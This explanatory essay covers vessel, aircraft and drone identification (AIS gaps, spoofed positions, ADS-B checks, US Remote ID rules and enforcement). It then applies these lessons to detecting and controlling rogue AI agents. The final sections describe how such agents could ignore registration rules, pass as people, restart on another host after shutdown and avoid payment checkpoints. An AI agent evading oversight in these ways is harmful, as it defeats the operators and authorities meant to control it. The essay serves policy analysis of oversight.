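The radar picks up more than 90% of vessels at least 50 metres long and more than 70% of those around 25 metres, but it misses most boats under 15 metres. The satellites passed over a given place only about every six days, so they could not follow a ship on its voyage. Judging by AIS data alone, Europe and Asia appear to do about the same amount of industrial fishing, but 70% of the fishing vessels on the radar images were in Asia. Paolo and colleagues also found dense, untracked fishing west of the Korean Peninsula. It peaked each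 May, when China bans fishing in its own waters.

Untracked vessels were not necessarily operating illegally. Many were not required to carry AIS, and some governments restrict data from receivers on shore. Most of the untracked cargo and energy vessels were in Asian waters where satellites receive AIS poorly, so many of them may have been broadcasting.

### Why ships go silent

Some vessels have AIS and turn it off. In *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels*, Welch, Clavelle and colleagues (2022) looked for them in 3.7 billion AIS messages sent by fishing vessels from 2017 to 2019. A gap in a vessel's messages is only weak evidence that someone turned AIS off deliberately. Crowded radio channels and poor equipment can also cause gaps, as Ford, Peel and colleagues (2018) note in *Detecting suspicious activities at sea based on anomalies in Automatic Identification Systems*. *Unseen overlap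 between fishing vessels and top predators in the northeast Pacific* attributes only 11% to 16% of unseen fishing activity in that region to deliberate switching-off, and most of the rest to technical problems.

Welch and colleagues therefore wrote rules to identify gaps that were probably deliberate, and looked only at waters more than 50 nautical miles from shore. They found more than 55,000 such gaps, which hid up to 6% of the vessels' activity. The 6% leaves out vessels that never use AIS, so it is compatible with the much larger share that Paolo and colleagues found. More than 40% of the fishing vessels in these waters had switched off AIS at least once.

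To learn why vessels switch off their transponders, Welch and colleagues compared where they did so with where they fished. Many gaps in transmission began near the edge of another country's fishing zone, or where refrigerated cargo ships were waiting to take on fish. Both patterns are suspicious, since a vessel might be entering the zone without permission or passing on an illegal catch. But tuna vessels also tended to switch off their transponders near pirate activity, off West Africa and in the Arabian Sea. Trawlers did so over rich fishing grounds, probably to hide the locations from competitors.

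American trawlers off Alaska were among the vessels that often disappeared from AIS. This hid them from the public, but the US authorities could still follow them through a separate vessel monitoring system, which crews may not legally turn off and competitors cannot receive.

One fishing vessel switched off its AIS before meeting a cargo ship but left on a second device attached to its fishing gear, which revealed the meeting. Both ships had permission to transfer fish, although switching off the AIS made the meeting look like an attempt to hide an illegal transfer.

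A missing AIS signal can still be informative about particular groups of vessels. *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar* reports that only a handful of the few hundred vessels on an illegal-fishing list used AIS in 2020 and 2021. It also cites a review of about 200 vessels with reported forced labour, which found that only about a quarter broadcast AIS. That is about the same as the share of all industrial fishing vessels that were trackable in the radar study. The low share is more informative if the forced-labour vessels worked far out at sea, where Welch and colleagues estimate that vessels with AIS do 50% to 80% of the fishing.

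Proving that a ship committed a crime usually takes evidence beyond a gap in its AIS transponder signal. The fishing vessel *Oyang 77* switched off its AIS nine times beside Argentina's fishing zone. Argentina could charge it with illegal fishing because the coast guard caught it and escorted it to port.

### False positions and borrowed identities

A crew can also keep broadcasting but send another ship's identification number or false coordinates, because AIS messages carry no signature. Some of these false broadcasts are easy to spot. If the same number appears off Peru and off Japan on the same afternoon, at least one of the ships is using a number that isn't its own.

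A single plausible false report is harder to catch without a second source of evidence. *A Hybrid Framework for Maritime Surveillance* describes systems that compare a ship's radar track with its AIS track and raise an alarm when they differ. Suppose a trawler inside a marine reserve reports a position 200 kilometres away. Its AIS data alone would suggest that it was obeying the law, but a radar image would show open water at the reported position and a vessel in the reserve with no matching AIS report.

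### Checking an aircraft's position

An aircraft with ADS-B works out its position by satellite navigation and broadcasts it every second or so. Since these messages are unsigned, someone with a suitable transmitter could broadcast the position of an aircraft that doesn't exist. Air traffic controllers can tolerate this risk where they have radar, which detects real aircraft whether or not they broadcast. They also have flight plans and radio contact with pilots.

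Receivers on the ground can also check a reported position by timing the signal. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a millionth of a second. Suppose a message gives an aircraft's position as 30 kilometres from receiver A and 60 kilometres from receiver B. The message should reach A 100 millionths of a second before B. If it reaches B first, the position is false. With enough receivers, operators can work out where the signal came from. This check is hard to fool because a forger who writes a false position into the message must also make it reach each receiver at the right time.

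These checks are weaker over oceans, where there is little or no radar. They also don't directly help a private pilot who relies on a cockpit display of nearby ADS-B signals.

Each aircraft normally broadcasts a permanent code that anyone can look up in a public registry to find the owner. Hobbyists collect these signals and publish the movements of private jets. In response, the FAA offers a Privacy ICAO Address (*UAV Traffic Management*, 2022), a temporary code that the public registry does not link to the owner. The FAA knows which aircraft has the code, so it can still identify the owner. The protection is limited because anyone who sees the aircraft land can read the registration on its side and connect it to the new code.

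### The American rule for drones

Remote ID has applied to drone pilots since 16 September 2023, but the FAA generally did not penalize violations until 16 March 2024, according to State Aviation Journal's *FAA Ends Discretionary Enforcement Policy on Drone Remote Identification*. The maximum fine in the table comes from Flying's *FAA Remote ID Rule for Drones Takes Full Effect*. A drone with built-in Remote ID must broadcast from take-off to shutdown. An older drone can use an add-on module, which broadcasts the take-off point instead of the pilot's current position. The federal rules in eCFR's *Operating Requirement* require the pilot to land as soon as practicable if the broadcast fails in flight.

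Drones may fly without Remote ID at sites that the FAA has recognised for clubs and schools, as long as the drone and pilot stay within the site and the pilot can see the drone. The FAA can also exempt aeronautical research. These exceptions weaken security only slightly, because police can look up where the sites are. They can then infer that a drone without Remote ID is probably lawful over a club's field but probably unlawful over a prison.

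FAA guidance lets drones with built-in Remote ID broadcast a temporary session ID instead of their serial number. A neighbour who recorded the signals could then not tell that the same drone had flown on Monday and Friday. But the broadcast would still give the pilot's location. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) warns that an attacker could use Remote ID to track the pilot, and describes proposals to encrypt the pilot's location. Encrypting it seems sensible, since other aircraft need the drone's location but not the pilot's.

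Drones commonly send Remote ID as plain text without authentication, so an attacker can copy, replay or invent messages, according to *PLA for Drone RID Frames via Motion Estimation and Consistency Verification* (2026). *Remote ID Spoofing-Aware Trajectory Planning for Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026) addresses the danger that false messages could cause a collision if other drones steer by them.

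Ordinary digital signatures can be slow on a small drone's hardware, so *TBRD* (2025) proposes a faster method. The drone attaches to each message a short code computed with a secret key, then publishes the key slightly later. A receiver that got the message before the key was published can be confident that nobody else computed the code. In tests, this took about 10 milliseconds per message, compared with 1.2 seconds for a digital signature. Like a signed web request, the message would show who sent it but not whether its contents were true.

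### The privacy challenge

Tyler Brennan, a drone user and drone shop owner, asked a federal appeals court to strike down the rule, arguing that it amounted to constant government surveillance without a warrant. The court rejected his challenge in July 2022, reasoning that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy when they fly a drone in the open air (Pillard, 2022, *Brennan v. Dickson*).

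The court also relied on how little the broadcasts reveal. Recreational pilots flew an average of about 94 minutes a month, and the signal reached only about a mile. The FAA had dropped an earlier plan to have private companies log every flight over the internet. The serial number does not name anyone, and the rule lets only the FAA match it to the owner's registration. The court left open whether a pilot could successfully challenge a particular use of the system, such as prolonged police tracking.

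### Police with a serial number

Remote ID was supposed to help police find people who fly drones where they shouldn't. *Drones* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that it did little of this at first. State, local and tribal police knew little about Remote ID and had received no guidance from the FAA on using it. An officer who picked up a drone's serial number had to ask an FAA liaison agent for the owner's name. There were 25 such agents for the whole country. They typically replied within 48 hours, but most small drones can stay in the air for less than an hour.

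Access has since improved. By January 2026 the FAA had built a system that lets authorised users look up registrations directly, and in March it showed police an app for this at a conference. But GAO still lists the Department of Homeland Security's app as unfinished, and the Department of Justice chose not to join the FAA's system.

An officer doesn't always need the owner's name, because the drone's broadcast shows where the pilot is. This works only if the drone is broadcasting and the officer is close enough to receive it. *Three Take-Aways From the FAA’s Assure A50 sUAS Traffic Analysis Study* (McNabb, 2025) reports that sensors received Remote ID reliably only within about a mile. Barely half of registered commercial drones and about a third of recreational ones were broadcasting during the study.

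Those shares are hard to interpret. A Remote ID receiver can't detect a silent drone, so researchers need another source to count the silent ones. If they use the registry, they can't distinguish an unused drone from one that flies illegally. An earlier phase of the project, described in ASSURE's *sUAS Traffic Analysis*, used 166 sensors that recorded only drones made by DJI. DJI had about 76% of the market, but the sensors would have missed any home-built drone.

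Careless pilots are probably easier to catch than malicious ones. *Drone seizures and arrests for flying too close to World Cup events* (Skores, 2026) reports that a Texas man faces charges for flying a drone too close to a World Cup event in Houston while trying to film a church. Someone planning an attack could disable Remote ID or build a drone without it. Police would then need equipment that detects the drone itself and the legal authority to act.

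In July 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission waived some of its rules so that state and local police and prisons could use approved counter-drone equipment sooner, according to sUAS News' *FCC Takes Quick Action to Support Implementation of SAFER SKIES Act* (2026). In November the government set up a process for federal agencies to evaluate and deploy equipment that can track, disable or take over unauthorised drones. Even with better sensors, the authorities will have to separate dangerous flights from many harmless ones. Newsweek's *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* (2026) reports that owners had registered more than a million drones by December 2024 and that most drone activity is legal.

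### Who could play the part of radar and ports for AI agents

A missing broadcast is useful evidence only if an independent sensor detects the silent craft and someone can reach it or its operator. Argentina had a coast guard at the edge of its zone, and police can walk up to a drone's pilot. Rules that require AI agents to register or sign would also need an independent way to detect agents that don't comply and someone able to act against them, or rogue agents could ignore the rules.

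Unlike a coast guard, a website detects every visitor, because no agent can fetch a page without sending a request. But the site may be unable to tell an agent from a person. Radar measures a ship's hull, which the owner cannot easily change, whereas an agent's operator controls most of what a site measures, such as the browser's settings.

Other companies see things that are harder for an operator to disguise.

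| Company | What it can see if the agent hides | What it can do | Agents it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network operator, such as Cloudflare | Traffic from one source to many sites | Slow or block requests to its customers | Those that pass for people or visit other sites |
| Cloud host | Who rents a machine and how much it sends | Shut the machine down | Those on home computers or at another host |
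| Company that runs the AI model | The agent's instructions and output | Close the account | Those that use a downloaded model |
| Payment firm | Who pays whom | Decline the payment or freeze the account | Those that spend nothing, or use cryptocurrency |

A cloud host could copy the radar study's method by listing the rented machines that send large numbers of web requests, removing those whose agents are known to sign their requests, and examining the rest. Like the untracked fishing fleet, the rest would be mostly lawful, including uptime monitors, researchers' scrapers and software that checks for updates. The host would need a further reason to act, such as complaints from several sites about the same machine. Sites would have to know where to send the complaints, and the host would have to answer them faster than the FAA's liaison agents did.

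Combining what these companies see would reveal more, but it would also let them watch much ordinary activity. The Alaskan trawlers already have the kind of privacy that the AI Frontiers article proposes for agents. The arrangement works off Alaska because American authorities regulate those vessels, whereas an agent's user, operator, host and target may be in four different countries.

### Where the comparison fails

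An owner loses an expensive asset when a coast guard seizes a ship, but the operator of a rogue agent that one host shuts down can start a copy at another within minutes. Copying also removes one of the best checks on AIS, the system ships use to broadcast their identity and position. The same ship's number in two oceans exposes a fraud because a ship can be in only one place, whereas an honest company's agent may visit thousands of sites at the same moment under one name.

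Ports matter because a fishing vessel needs fuel and a buyer for its catch, but they don't give complete control over vessels. Welch and colleagues describe the suspicion that some fleets fish illegally in Argentine waters and pass the catch to cargo ships on the high seas, so that they never have to bring it into port themselves. AI agents can avoid such checkpoints even more easily, since many never need to make a payment.

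There is also less time to detect a rogue agent than a ship. A trawler may stay in the same waters for weeks, so a satellite that passes every six days has a fair chance of seeing it. An agent can complete a break-in with a single request, so a host that investigates the next day may stop further attacks but is too late to prevent the first.

Honest AI agents already have a better way to identify themselves than the transponder systems on ships, aircraft and drones. Web Bot Auth lets an operator sign requests in a way that makes it very hard for a stranger to impersonate it. However, there are not enough independent ways to find dishonest agents.

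Requiring agents in general to identify themselves would also raise harder privacy questions than Remote ID did. The American court was reassured that drone flights are short, the signals stay local and the FAA does not plan to keep them. A personal agent may work all day on its user's shopping, health and job applications, and every site it visits can store its identifier indefinitely.
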